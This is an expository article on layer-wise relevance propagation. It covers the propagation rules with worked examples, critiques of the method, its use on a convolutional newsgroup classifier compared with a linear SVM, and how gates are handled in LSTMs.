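# Relevance explanations for text classifiers and video action recognition

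## What a relevance explanation is and how it is computed

A relevance explanation divides the score that a classifier gives one input among the parts of that input. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a document, and pixels or small patches across successive frames in a video. People who build or audit classifiers use these explanations to find out what a model relied on, and whether it reached a correct answer for a bad reason. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a competition-winning image model that recognised horses by a copyright tag.

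*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), first for images. LRP passes a score backwards through a neural network until every pixel has a share of it. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applied LRP to documents, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) demonstrated it on photographs, newsgroup messages and videos of human actions.

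A classifier computes a score, also called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. LRP starts from the class score. The probability would be a poorer starting point because it also rises when the scores of competing classes fall.

A linear classifier's score is easy to divide among its input features. If the class score is $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the relevance of feature $i$ is its contribution, $w_i x_i$. Apart from the constant $b$, these relevances add up to the class score. They depend on the input as well as the model, so a feature can matter in one case and not in another. Positive relevance counts for the class and negative relevance against it. A deep network has many nonlinear layers, so its score is not a simple sum of feature contributions. LRP handles this by treating each neuron as a small linear classifier.

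### Passing relevance backwards

A neuron $j$ receives values $x_i$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds a bias $b_j$. Write $z_{ij}=x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$, and $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$ for the total. In most image networks the neuron then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero. LRP runs the network forwards once, stores these values, and works back:

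1. Pick a class. Give its output neuron a relevance equal to the class score, and give the other output neurons zero.
2. Let each neuron $j$ send a message to every neuron that feeds it, in proportion to what that neuron contributed. Under the basic rule the message is $R_{i\leftarrow j}=\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$.
3. Add up the messages arriving at each lower neuron: $R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$.
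4. Repeat, layer by layer, down to the input.

The messages leaving a neuron add up to the relevance it held, so every layer has the same total relevance as the output, a property called conservation. Biases disturb it slightly because each one keeps the fraction $b_j/z_j$ of its neuron's relevance, unless the user spreads that share over the inputs. The procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass of training. Some layers need special treatment. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a window, sends all its relevance to the input that held that value. The gates of recurrent networks and the attention layers of transformers need their own rules because they multiply computed values together.

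Very different explanations can satisfy conservation. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that giving every pixel an equal share and giving the whole score to the first pixel both conserve the total. The content of an explanation therefore depends on the rule for splitting relevance, and there are several such rules.

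### The main rules

The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$, to keep it away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}R_j$$

The epsilon rule loses some relevance at each neuron. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives the exact fraction lost in a layer without biases as $\varepsilon/(|z_j|+\varepsilon)$. Neurons whose inputs nearly cancel out therefore lose the largest fraction, which makes the map sparser. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output and the basic rule only for the very top layers. They note that the epsilon rule also worked well on a convolutional text classifier.

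The z-plus rule follows positive contributions alone. With $z_{ij}^{+}=\max(0,z_{ij})$,

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^{+}}R_j$$

It suits layers whose inputs are never negative, such as those that follow a ReLU, and is usually used in the convolutional layers of image networks. Because it has no parameter to tune, the same researchers suggest trying it first on the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network.

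The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user weight them:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^{+}}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^{-}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Here $z_{ij}^{-}$ is the negative part of the contribution. (The 2015 paper writes a plus sign and requires $\alpha+\beta=1$, so its $\beta$ has the opposite sign.) Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives z-plus. Practitioners choose a larger $\beta$ for convolutional layers when they want to see evidence against the class. But if a neuron receives any negative contribution, however small, it sends out negative messages with a total magnitude of $\beta R_j$. A gentler alternative, the gamma rule, multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$ and approaches z-plus as $\gamma$ grows.

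The first layer is a special case, because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing but always lie between known limits $l_i\le 0$ and $h_i\ge 0$. The bounded-input rule, or z-beta rule, uses those limits:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}-l_i w_{ij}^{+}-h_i w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'}\left(z_{i'j}-l_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}-h_{i'} w_{i'j}^{-}\right)}R_j$$

Where inputs have no limits, the w-squared rule splits relevance in proportion to $w_{ij}^2$ instead.

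### One score, several answers

For example, the simple classifier $f=3x_1-2x_2$ gives the input $x=(2,1)$ a class score of $6-2=4$. The table also includes sensitivity analysis, an older method that scores each input variable by the squared derivative of the class score with respect to that variable.

| Method | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −2 | 4 |
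| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon=1$ | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Z-plus rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Z-beta rule, inputs between 0 and 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, and the rows differ because each rule measures something different. The basic rule measures how much each input raised or lowered the score compared with an input of all zeros. The z-plus rule divides the score among the inputs that raised it, so $x_2$ gets zero, the same as if the classifier did not use it. The z-beta rule gives $x_2$ a positive value because $x_2$ lowered the score by only two points at its actual value of 1, when it could have been 3 and lowered the score by six.

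Sensitivity analysis measures how steeply the score changes as the input changes. For this classifier it gives the values 9 and 4 at every input, including $(0,0)$, where the score is zero and there is nothing to explain. These values add up to 13, the squared length of the gradient. Arras and colleagues note that sensitivity analysis divides up this quantity instead of the score. Samek, Wiegand and Müller illustrate the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flowers could reveal more of the bird and raise the score for "rooster", so a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, although they are not evidence of a rooster.

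Four other methods are common alternatives to LRP. Gradient times input multiplies each input value by the derivative of the class score with respect to it. Integrated Gradients averages that derivative along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map of regions. Occlusion blanks out one part of the input and records how much the prediction falls. On the linear example above, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from a zero reference, and occlusion measured on the class score all give 6 and −2, as the basic rule does, but their results can differ when the model is nonlinear.

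### Where the rules come from

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement, and deep Taylor decomposition supplies a derivation for some of them. Montavon and colleagues treat the relevance of a neuron as a function of its inputs, $R_j=c_j\max(0,\sum_i x_i w_{ij}+b_j)$, with $c_j$ held constant. They choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which this function reaches zero, and expand the function around it to first order. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so the expansion leaves no remainder, and input $i$ receives $c_j w_{ij}(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$. The choice of root determines the rule. Choosing the nearest root without restriction gives the w-squared rule, and searching only within the range of legal pixel values gives the z-beta rule. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights gives the z-plus rule. In the example, this moves $(2,1)$ to $(\tfrac{2}{3},1)$, where the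 score is zero, and $x_2$ receives no relevance because it has not moved. Samek and colleagues fit the epsilon and gamma rules into the same scheme, with the basic rule as the limit in which the reference point shrinks to zero. The alpha-beta rule has no such derivation except where it coincides with z-plus.

How much this supports the rules is disputed. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, observe that a first-order expansion holds only if the root lies in the same linear region of the network as the input, where the gradient is the same. The rules do not guarantee this, and on a small random network with three layers, each rule they tried produced some roots outside the region. They also prove that if the roots stay constant within a region, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input, which it was meant to improve on, and that if the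 roots vary with the input, the theory leaves so much freedom that it can justify any explanation. The second result is more damaging because it means the derivation cannot be used to distinguish a good map from a bad one. Doing so requires tests on the model itself, and these tests have to separate faithfulness (whether the map reflects what the model used) from plausibility (whether it matches reasons people find good).

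### What z-plus leaves out

Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that purely positive maps assume the model has found no contradictory evidence, but it often has. For example, Bach and colleagues gave a network trained on handwritten digits a "2" and computed the relevance towards class "6". The lower part of the digit was strongly positive because a 6 has a similar curve there. The upper arc was strongly negative and outweighed it, and the score for "6" was below zero. A z-plus map cannot show this conflict because it contains only positive relevance.

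The omission does more harm in networks with several layers, where contributions can cancel. Suppose one hidden neuron computes $x_1+x_2$, another computes $x_1$, and the class score is the first minus the second. The score then equals $x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect on it. At the input $(1,1)$, the score is 1, and the basic rule gives the hidden neurons relevances of 2 and −1. The 2 is split equally between the inputs and the −1 goes to $x_1$, so $x_1$ correctly receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 1. The z-plus rule drops the negative branch and gives each input one half. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, records this as a known defect of LRP, in which certain rules can assign relevance to an input that the function does not use.

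The problem gets worse with depth. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that applying z-plus through many layers amounts to multiplying many matrices without negative entries, and that such a product converges to a rank-one matrix. The lower layers therefore converge to one fixed pattern, and the upper layers can do little except rescale it. On VGG-16, an image network from 2014, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical. The popular setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ also converged. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more charitably, as representations of the input information that a network used rather than as scores.

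*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) confirms the problem on 200 photographs, where every rule it compares except the basic one ranks the pixels almost the same way for a second class as for the first. It also reports a second problem with z-plus, which lost 45% of the class score at the median on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 network whose hidden values take both signs. The loss occurs where a layer adds two negative contributions, which leaves no positive share to follow.

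The usual remedy is to mix rules, using epsilon or basic near the output, z-plus or gamma in the convolutional layers, and z-beta on the pixels. The resulting maps do change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge this but call the gain limited. For example, if the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid of positions, the layers above it can raise or lower the relevance of each of the 64 regions, but the fine detail within each region stays fixed. Readers can therefore put some trust in which regions are bright, but less in the crisp outlines.

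### Small denominators and relative LRP

Keeping negative contributions causes a different problem when they nearly cancel the positive ones. If the example neuron is in a hidden layer and its inputs are $(2, 2.95)$, the contributions are 6 and −5.9, which sum to 0.1. When a relevance of 1 arrives from the layer above, the basic rule sends 60 to the first input and −59 to the second. These values still sum to 1, so relevance is conserved, but they are so inflated that the map is useless.

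This happens less often than the formula suggests. In a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, the relevance reaching a neuron equals its activation times a gradient, so the numerator shrinks in proportion to the denominator. The basic rule is then the same as gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) computes it in that form, which has no fraction and needs no stabiliser. The problem remains where a different rule in the layers above has broken the proportion.

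Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose to drop the division by the sum altogether. In their relative LRP, a neuron with $M_j$ inputs sends

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{1}{M_j}\,x_i w_{ij}\,R_j$$

and a further constant adjusts for the size of the layer. On the worked example this gives 12 and −4. The proportion matches the basic rule and the total is 8, twice the class score, which is what the authors mean by conservation up to a factor. In deeper networks the proportions shift as well, because each neuron passes on its relevance multiplied by the size of its own summed input, and weakly driven neurons fade from the map. The method has no parameters to set, although networks with skip connections still require a division to balance the two branches.

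The evidence for it is limited so far. Nyiri and Gibaru tested it only on images. In their digit experiment, they kept the highest-ranked pixels, blackened the rest and measured whether the network still recognised the digit. All the rules they compared quickly passed 95% accuracy, so the test barely distinguishes them. Their version of the basic rule also leaves the bias out of the denominator. A neuron can then be active because of its bias while the denominator is close to zero, so this omission may cause some of the instability they set out to fix.

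### What changes outside images

LRP's arithmetic does not depend on the input being pixels, but several common practices for using it do. Words are discrete and cannot change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so text models represent each token (a word or a piece of one) by an embedding, a vector of numbers. The backward pass ends at the components of these vectors. Arras and colleagues sum the relevance of a word's components, which preserves the sign and the total. Embedding components can be positive or negative and have no natural limits, so there is no obvious range to use in the z-beta rule. Gradients are also harder to interpret, because a small step away from the embedding of "shuttle" usually lands on a point that represents no word.

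Text varies in length, too, whereas image classifiers usually resize every picture to the same size. The network that Arras and colleagues explained slides its filters along the document and keeps only each filter's strongest response. Relevance flows back only to the positions that produced those responses, so in a long document most words may receive none. The average relevance per word is therefore not directly comparable between short and long texts.

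LRP can be applied unchanged to a 3D convolutional network for video, which extends an image network's filters over time as well as height and width. But time differs from the spatial dimensions. Mirroring a photograph of a rooster still leaves a rooster, while reversing a clip of someone opening a door makes it show someone closing it. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, and the amount of movement between them depends on the frame rate as well as the scene. A moving hand occupies different pixels in each frame, so its relevance is scattered along a path. When the explanation highlights a patch of a frame, the model may have used the object's appearance, which a single photograph would show, or its motion, which is visible only across frames.

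## Explaining a document classifier word by word

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) first applied LRP to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, where they explained word by word the decisions of a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The network has one convolutional layer, so a reader can follow relevance through every step. A longer study by Arras and colleagues, published as a preprint in December 2016 and in a journal in August 2017, added a linear classifier for comparison and proposed a measure of how explainable a model is.

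### From words to a class score

The network receives each word as an embedding of 300 numbers from word2vec, a 2013 method that learns embeddings by predicting a word from its neighbours. These embeddings stay fixed while the classifier trains. A document of $L$ words becomes a table with $D=300$ rows and $L$ columns, in which $x_{i,t}$ is component $i$ of the word at position $t$. The forward pass has three steps:

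1. **Convolution.** Each of $F$ filters slides along the document and responds to $H$ consecutive words at a time. The response of filter $j$ at position $t$ is $x_{j,t}=\max\left(0,\sum_{i,\tau}x_{i,t-\tau}\,w_{ij\tau}+b_j\right)$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to $H-1$.
2. **Max-pooling.** The network keeps only the strongest response of each filter, $x_j=\max_t x_{j,t}$.
3. **Output.** The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of these maxima, $x_k=\sum_j x_j w_{jk}+b_k$.

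After the second step, the network keeps no record of where in the document a filter responded. It classifies a post by the short phrases that produce the strongest filter responses, whatever order they come in.

### From the class score back to words

The backward pass starts from the class score, $R_k=x_k$. At the output layer, filter $j$ receives

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{x_jw_{jk}+\frac{1}{F}(b_k+\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'k}+b_k+\varepsilon_k}\,R_k$$

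where $\varepsilon_k$ is 0.01 with the sign of $x_k$. Since only one class has any relevance to pass on, this message is the whole of $R_j$.

Next, the winner-take-all rule for max-pooling assigns all of $R_j$ to the position with the strongest response, which also receives the gradient during training.

The convolutional layer then divides the winner's relevance among the $H\times D$ numbers that the filter read at that position:

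$$R_{(i,t-\tau)\leftarrow(j,t)}=\frac{x_{i,t-\tau}w_{ij\tau}+\frac{1}{HD}(b_j+\varepsilon_j)}{\sum_{i',\tau'}x_{i',t-\tau'}w_{i'j\tau'}+b_j+\varepsilon_j}\,R_{j,t}$$

The journal version gives this formula correctly, but the preprint by Arras and colleagues omits the final factor, $R_{j,t}$. Without it, the messages from each position add up to one, even for positions that max-pooling did not select and whose relevance is therefore zero.

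A word can receive relevance messages from many filters, including those that start at the word before it. The relevance of each embedding component is the sum of its messages, $R_{i,t}=\sum_{j,\tau}R_{(i,t)\leftarrow(j,t+\tau)}$, and the relevance of the word is the sum over its components, $R_t=\sum_i R_{i,t}$. Suppose the embedding of "shuttle" has two components, 2 and 1, and a filter has the weights 2 and −1. If the filter's whole response passes back as relevance, the components receive 4 and −1, and the word receives 3.

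Unlike the usual epsilon rule, these formulas lose no relevance. Their numerators also contain equal shares of $\varepsilon$ and of the bias, so the word relevances add up to the full class score. However, every filter receives a share of the output bias, even a filter that responded nowhere in the document. All the positions of such a filter tie at zero, and its share goes to whichever one the program picks. With several hundred filters each share is small, but these shares alone can give an unimportant word a faint colour.

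### A worked example with three words

For example, a network might classify the document "shuttle reached orbit" using two filters, A and B, that each read one word at a time. The output weights are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and there are no biases. A responds most strongly to "shuttle", with a value of 3, and B responds most strongly to "orbit", with a value of 4. The class score is therefore $3\times1+4\times0.5=5$.

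| Word | Filter A | Filter B | Relevance | Fall in score if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuttle | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| orbit | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

Under winner-take-all, "shuttle" gets the relevance of 3 that came through filter A, and "orbit" gets the 2 that came through filter B. But deleting "shuttle" lowers the score only from 5 to 4, because "orbit" then has the largest response in filter A, at 2. Deleting "orbit" lowers the score from 5 to 3.5, because "reached" then has the largest response in filter B, at 1.

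"Shuttle" matters more by relevance, but "orbit" matters more by leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone. The leave-one-out values add up to only 2.5, half the class score, because when one word is removed, the other makes up for part of the loss. Deleting both words lowers the score by 4.5, to 0.5. Relevance describes how the network arrived at its score, while leave-one-out describes what the score would have been for a different document. Someone who wants to know which single word to change to alter a decision needs leave-one-out.

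Repeated words make the difference clearer. If a post contains "orbit" twice and the filters read one word at a time, both occurrences produce identical responses. The program breaks the tie by giving all the relevance to one of them, usually the first. The other stays blank on the heatmap, even though the two are interchangeable and deleting either one changes nothing. Filters that read two words at a time usually avoid exact ties because the neighbouring words differ.

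### The linear classifier

The comparison model is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns one weight for each pair of word and class. Its input is a bag of words, a vector that ignores word order and has one entry for each of the 70,631 words in the training vocabulary. Arras and colleagues calculate each entry with TFIDF, which multiplies a word's count in the document by a factor that is larger for words found in few documents. They then scale the vector to length one.

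The class score is $s_c=\sum_i w_{ci}x_i+b_c$, and the relevance of word $i$ is

$$R_i=w_{ci}x_i+\frac{b_c}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of different vocabulary words in the document, and each of them receives an equal share of the bias. In a post with 200 such words and a bias of −1, each share is −0.005, so a word that raised the score by 0.003 would appear as weak evidence against the class. Sharing the bias equally does not affect the ranking of words within a document, but it can change the colour of the weakest ones.

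A word has the same relevance wherever it occurs in the post, because the model has only one entry for it. The network, in contrast, has a separate relevance for each position, so the same word can be red in one sentence and uncolored in the next.

### The newsgroup experiments

Arras and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups such as sci.space, sci.med and rec.motorcycles. It has 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts from a different period. They removed the headers, punctuation and numbers, and kept the first 400 words of each post.

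| Model | Filters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | none | 80.10% |
| Network, one word at a time | 600 | 79.79% |
| Network, two words at a time | 800 | 80.19% |
| Network, three words at a time | 600 | 79.75% |

The best network correctly classified about seven more of the 7,532 posts than the linear model did. Neither model set a record at the time. Arras and colleagues cite 83.0% as the best published result in their workshop paper, and they stopped tuning the networks once the accuracy was reasonable.

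Bag-of-words models remain competitive on this task. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, stripped signatures as well as headers, which makes the posts harder to classify. A naive Bayes classifier, another bag-of-words model, reached 71.2%. A 27-billion-parameter language model given no training examples reached 71.8% on a sample of 500 posts, and an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the training posts reached 76.3%. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a review since extended to methods published up to May 2026, find that fine-tuned transformers are generally the strongest text classifiers. They also criticize recent papers for largely ignoring simple models that do consistently well. Explanations of a linear classifier are therefore still useful in practice.

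### What the heatmaps and word lists showed

Arras and colleagues compared heatmaps for a sci.space post that both models classified correctly. In the heatmap for the sci.med class, the linear model gave large relevances, some positive and some negative, to "the", "is" and "of". It also treated "sickness", "mental" and "distress" as evidence against the medical class. The common words had an effect partly because the TFIDF factor in this study never falls below one, so even a word found in every document keeps its full count.

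The network's heatmap was sparser and concentrated on words clearly related to the topic. Arras and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling. Max-pooling alone does not guarantee a sparse map, because the best network has 800 filters and a post has at most 400 words, so in principle every word could produce some filter's strongest response. A sparse map requires many filters to respond most strongly to the same few words.

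The network could also use words that were not in its training data. "Weightlessness" does not occur in the training posts, so the linear model had no weight for it. But the word's embedding lies close to those of related words, and the network assigned it relevance for sci.space.

To summarise each class, Arras and colleagues computed relevance towards that class on every test post, whatever its real topic, and listed the words with the highest values. The network's lists contain terms typical of each topic. In the preprint, the top words are "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8) for sci.space, "symptoms" (7.3) for sci.med and "Graphics" (6.9) for comp.graphics.

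The linear model's lists contained some odder entries. For sci.space, "pat" came 7th, "henry" 13th and "nicho" 20th. In the training data, 54.1% of the occurrences of "pat" and 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in sci.space, and "nicho" occurred only there, in nine posts. The pronoun "she" came 20th for sci.med because it appeared 18 times in one test post. A single document can put a word on such a list because the ranking uses each word's highest value in any document.

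People who use this dataset know the problem with names well. *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a linear classifier on four of the groups. The classifier's five strongest words for alt.atheism include "keith" and "caltech", which appear in one participant's email address and recur when others quote him. scikit-learn's dataset guide, *Real world datasets*, recommends removing signatures and quoted text along with the headers. In the guide, doing this to the test posts lowered a naive Bayes classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.88 to 0.77. Arras and colleagues removed only the headers, so their models could still learn which people posted in which groups.

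They read the word lists as a sign that the network is better at identifying relevant words. The lists support the claim that its explanations are more plausible, since people would accept "spacecraft" as a reason and not "henry". But in a linear model, a word's relevance is its actual contribution to the score, apart from the shared bias, so if "henry" ranks high, the model used the name. The explanation correctly exposed a fault in the model and its data, which anyone checking the classifier would want to know about. The network's lists are weaker evidence that it avoided the same fault, because a name could influence many decisions without reaching the top 20.

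Arras and colleagues also saw no qualitative difference between the lists from LRP and those from sensitivity analysis, which uses squared derivatives. Within single posts, the two methods agreed less as more top words were compared. On 1,165 posts from three groups, they chose the same top word for the network in 81.9% of posts, the same top two in 42.6% and the same top four in only 4.0%. For the linear model, they chose the same top word in 50.9%.

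Sensitivity analysis also has no negative values, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. In a heatmap from the workshop paper, LRP gives "ride" strongly negative relevance for classes other than rec.motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis highlights it faintly.

### Three deletion experiments

To find out which method picked words that the network depended on, Arras and colleagues deleted up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and classified the posts again. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. They calculated the relevances only once, on the complete post. As a baseline, they deleted words at random and averaged the results over ten runs.

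| Posts at the start | Relevance towards | Words deleted first | Result with LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Most relevant | Accuracy fell fastest |
| Misclassified | True class | Most negative | Accuracy rose most |
| Misclassified | Predicted, wrong class | Most relevant | Accuracy rose most |

LRP gave the largest change in all three experiments and for all three networks. Sensitivity analysis did clearly better than random deletion in the first experiment but worse in the second, because the words it scores lowest, which are deleted first, have scores close to zero and barely affect the prediction.

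The second experiment therefore shows the value of signed relevance scores, which sensitivity analysis lacks by construction. It also uses the true class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that an explanation computed for the true class can leak that class, so that a selection of the input predicts it better than the whole input does. Removing the words that count against the true class will tend to push the prediction towards it. This is a legitimate way to check negative relevance, but it cannot correct errors in practice, where the true class is unknown. The third experiment avoids the problem by starting from the model's own mistaken prediction. Both experiments begin at zero accuracy, which can only rise, so the comparison with random deletion matters more than the rise itself.

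The experiments omit a more informative comparison, with gradient times input, which gives signed scores and takes one line of code in most software. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that this method's equivalence to LRP's basic rule extends to networks with max-pooling. The version of LRP used here differs from that rule only in the stabiliser and in how it distributes the biases. The experiments show that LRP beats the squared gradient, but they give no reason to expect it to beat gradient times input.

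In the first experiment, the networks that read two or three words at a time lost accuracy faster than the one that read single words. Arras and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the wider filters had learned phrases, since deleting one word of a phrase also makes its neighbour less informative. They did not run the test on the linear model, because removing an entry from a bag of words and zeroing an embedding are different operations. Later work has raised broader objections to deletion tests, chiefly that a post with many words deleted is unlike anything the model saw in training.

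### Document vectors and the explanatory power index

Since deletion could not compare the network with the linear model, Arras and colleagues devised another measure. They first condense each post into a summary vector, a sum of its word embeddings weighted by relevance. The word-level version uses one weight per word, and the element-wise version uses a separate weight for each embedding component:

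$$d_i=\sum_t R_t\,x_{i,t}\qquad\text{or}\qquad d_i=\sum_t R_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$$

For the linear model, the summary vector is the list of word relevances, with 70,631 entries. The relevances are always for the class that the model predicted.

Arras and colleagues then scale the vectors to length one and split them into two halves. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns each post in one half the most common topic among the $K$ most similar posts in the other. They average the accuracy over ten random splits and call the result for the best $K$ the explanatory power index. They reason that good explanations pick out meaningful words, and that posts with similar meaningful words should share a topic.

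| Weighting | Network, two words at a time (300 dimensions) | Linear model (70,631 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, element-wise | 0.8076 | not applicable |
| Sensitivity analysis, element-wise | 0.7993 | not applicable |
| LRP, word-level | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| Sensitivity analysis, word-level | 0.7767 | 0.7837 |
| TFIDF, no explanation | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| Equal weights, no explanation | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

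Arras and colleagues compare the best value for each model, 0.8076 against 0.7978, and conclude that the network is more explainable. The difference is significant only at the 0.10 level. LRP's advantage over TFIDF weighting is significant at the 0.05 level for both models.

The network beats the linear model only in the element-wise version, which uses 300 numbers per word. A heatmap shows a reader one number per word, and with one number per word the network scores 0.7847, below the linear model. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that the network is more comprehensible to people, and no people took part in the test.

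The two kinds of vector also behave differently regardless of the explanations. In the bag-of-words space, two posts are similar only if they share words, while in the embedding space "doctor" and "physician" are close. That favours the network, and the scikit-learn tutorial notes that high dimensionality harms nearest-neighbour classification of text. But the TFIDF baseline is almost eight points higher in the bag-of-words space. Over these baselines, LRP adds 12.6 points for the network and 3.9 for the linear model, but the network had more room to improve. There is no clear way to separate the quality of the explanations from the properties of the space. Arras and colleagues could have reduced the problem by using the linear model's relevances to weight the same word2vec embeddings.

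Even a shared space would leave another problem. The weights come from an explanation of the predicted class, so the summary vector contains information about the prediction itself. Jethani and colleagues prove that such explanations can make the predicted class look more likely than it is by leaving out features that favour other classes. If an "explanation" consisted only of the predicted class, coded as a 1 among nineteen zeros, posts with the same prediction would be each other's nearest neighbours. The index would then be close to the model's accuracy, about 0.80, even though the explanation identified no words. The reported values, 0.8076 and 0.7978, are both within 0.01 of that accuracy.

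Sensitivity analysis gives a second reason for doubt. It was worse than random deletion at finding words that counted against a class, but its element-wise index (0.7993) is higher than the linear model's (0.7978), which is based on an exact decomposition of the score.

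## Explaining recurrent text classifiers

A network that keeps only its strongest filter responses can sort posts by topic, but it handles negation poorly when the negating word is several words away from the word it reverses. Before transformers replaced them, recurrent networks were the usual models for such text. They read one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the words read so far. The most common kind was long short-term memory (LSTM), introduced in 1997.

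### How an LSTM reads a sentence

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word: a cell state $c$, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state $h$, which is what the rest of the network can see. At word $t$, with embedding $x_t$, it computes a candidate for storage, $g_t=\tanh(W_g h_{t-1}+U_g x_t+b_g)$. It also computes an input gate $i_t$, a forget gate $f_t$ and an output gate $o_t$. Each gate has the same form as the candidate but its own weights, and uses a sigmoid function, which keeps its values between 0 and 1. The two vectors then become

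$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The forget gate sets how much old memory survives, the input gate how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate how much of the memory shows. After the last word, a linear layer turns the hidden state into class scores. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that reads the sentence backwards, and joins the two final states.

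The usual LRP rules divide the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their values. The weights are fixed after training, so only the inputs receive relevance. In a product such as $f_t\odot c_{t-1}$, both factors depend on the words, and there are no separate terms to compare. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a stored value of 4, the arithmetic does not determine how much of the resulting 2 to attribute to the gate.

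### The gate rule and its alternatives

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) stipulates that when a gate multiplies a signal, the gate gets no relevance ($R_g=0$) and the signal gets all of it ($R_s=R_j$). The paper uses the epsilon rule for the weighted sums and passes relevance unchanged through the tanh.

The table compares this rule with three others on the same product, taking its value of 2 as the class score.

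| Rule | Gate (0.5) | Signal (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to signal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional split | 0.22 | 1.78 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When two factors are multiplied, gradient times input credits each with the whole product, which doubles the total. *MambaLRP* (2024) proves the same doubling for the gates of state-space models and removes it by holding half the product constant in the backward pass, which gives the equal split. Holding the gate constant instead gives the all-to-signal rule. In a real LSTM, the total rarely doubles in full, because the gradient through a sigmoid gate is almost zero when the gate is close to 0 or 1.

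Ding and colleagues proposed the proportional split in 2017 for machine translation. It divides relevance between the gate and the signal in proportion to each one's share of their sum, which the LSTM never computes. The rule gives wrong results when the signal is negative. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the product is −0.2, and the rule assigns −1 to the gate and +0.8 to the signal, even though the signal made the product negative.

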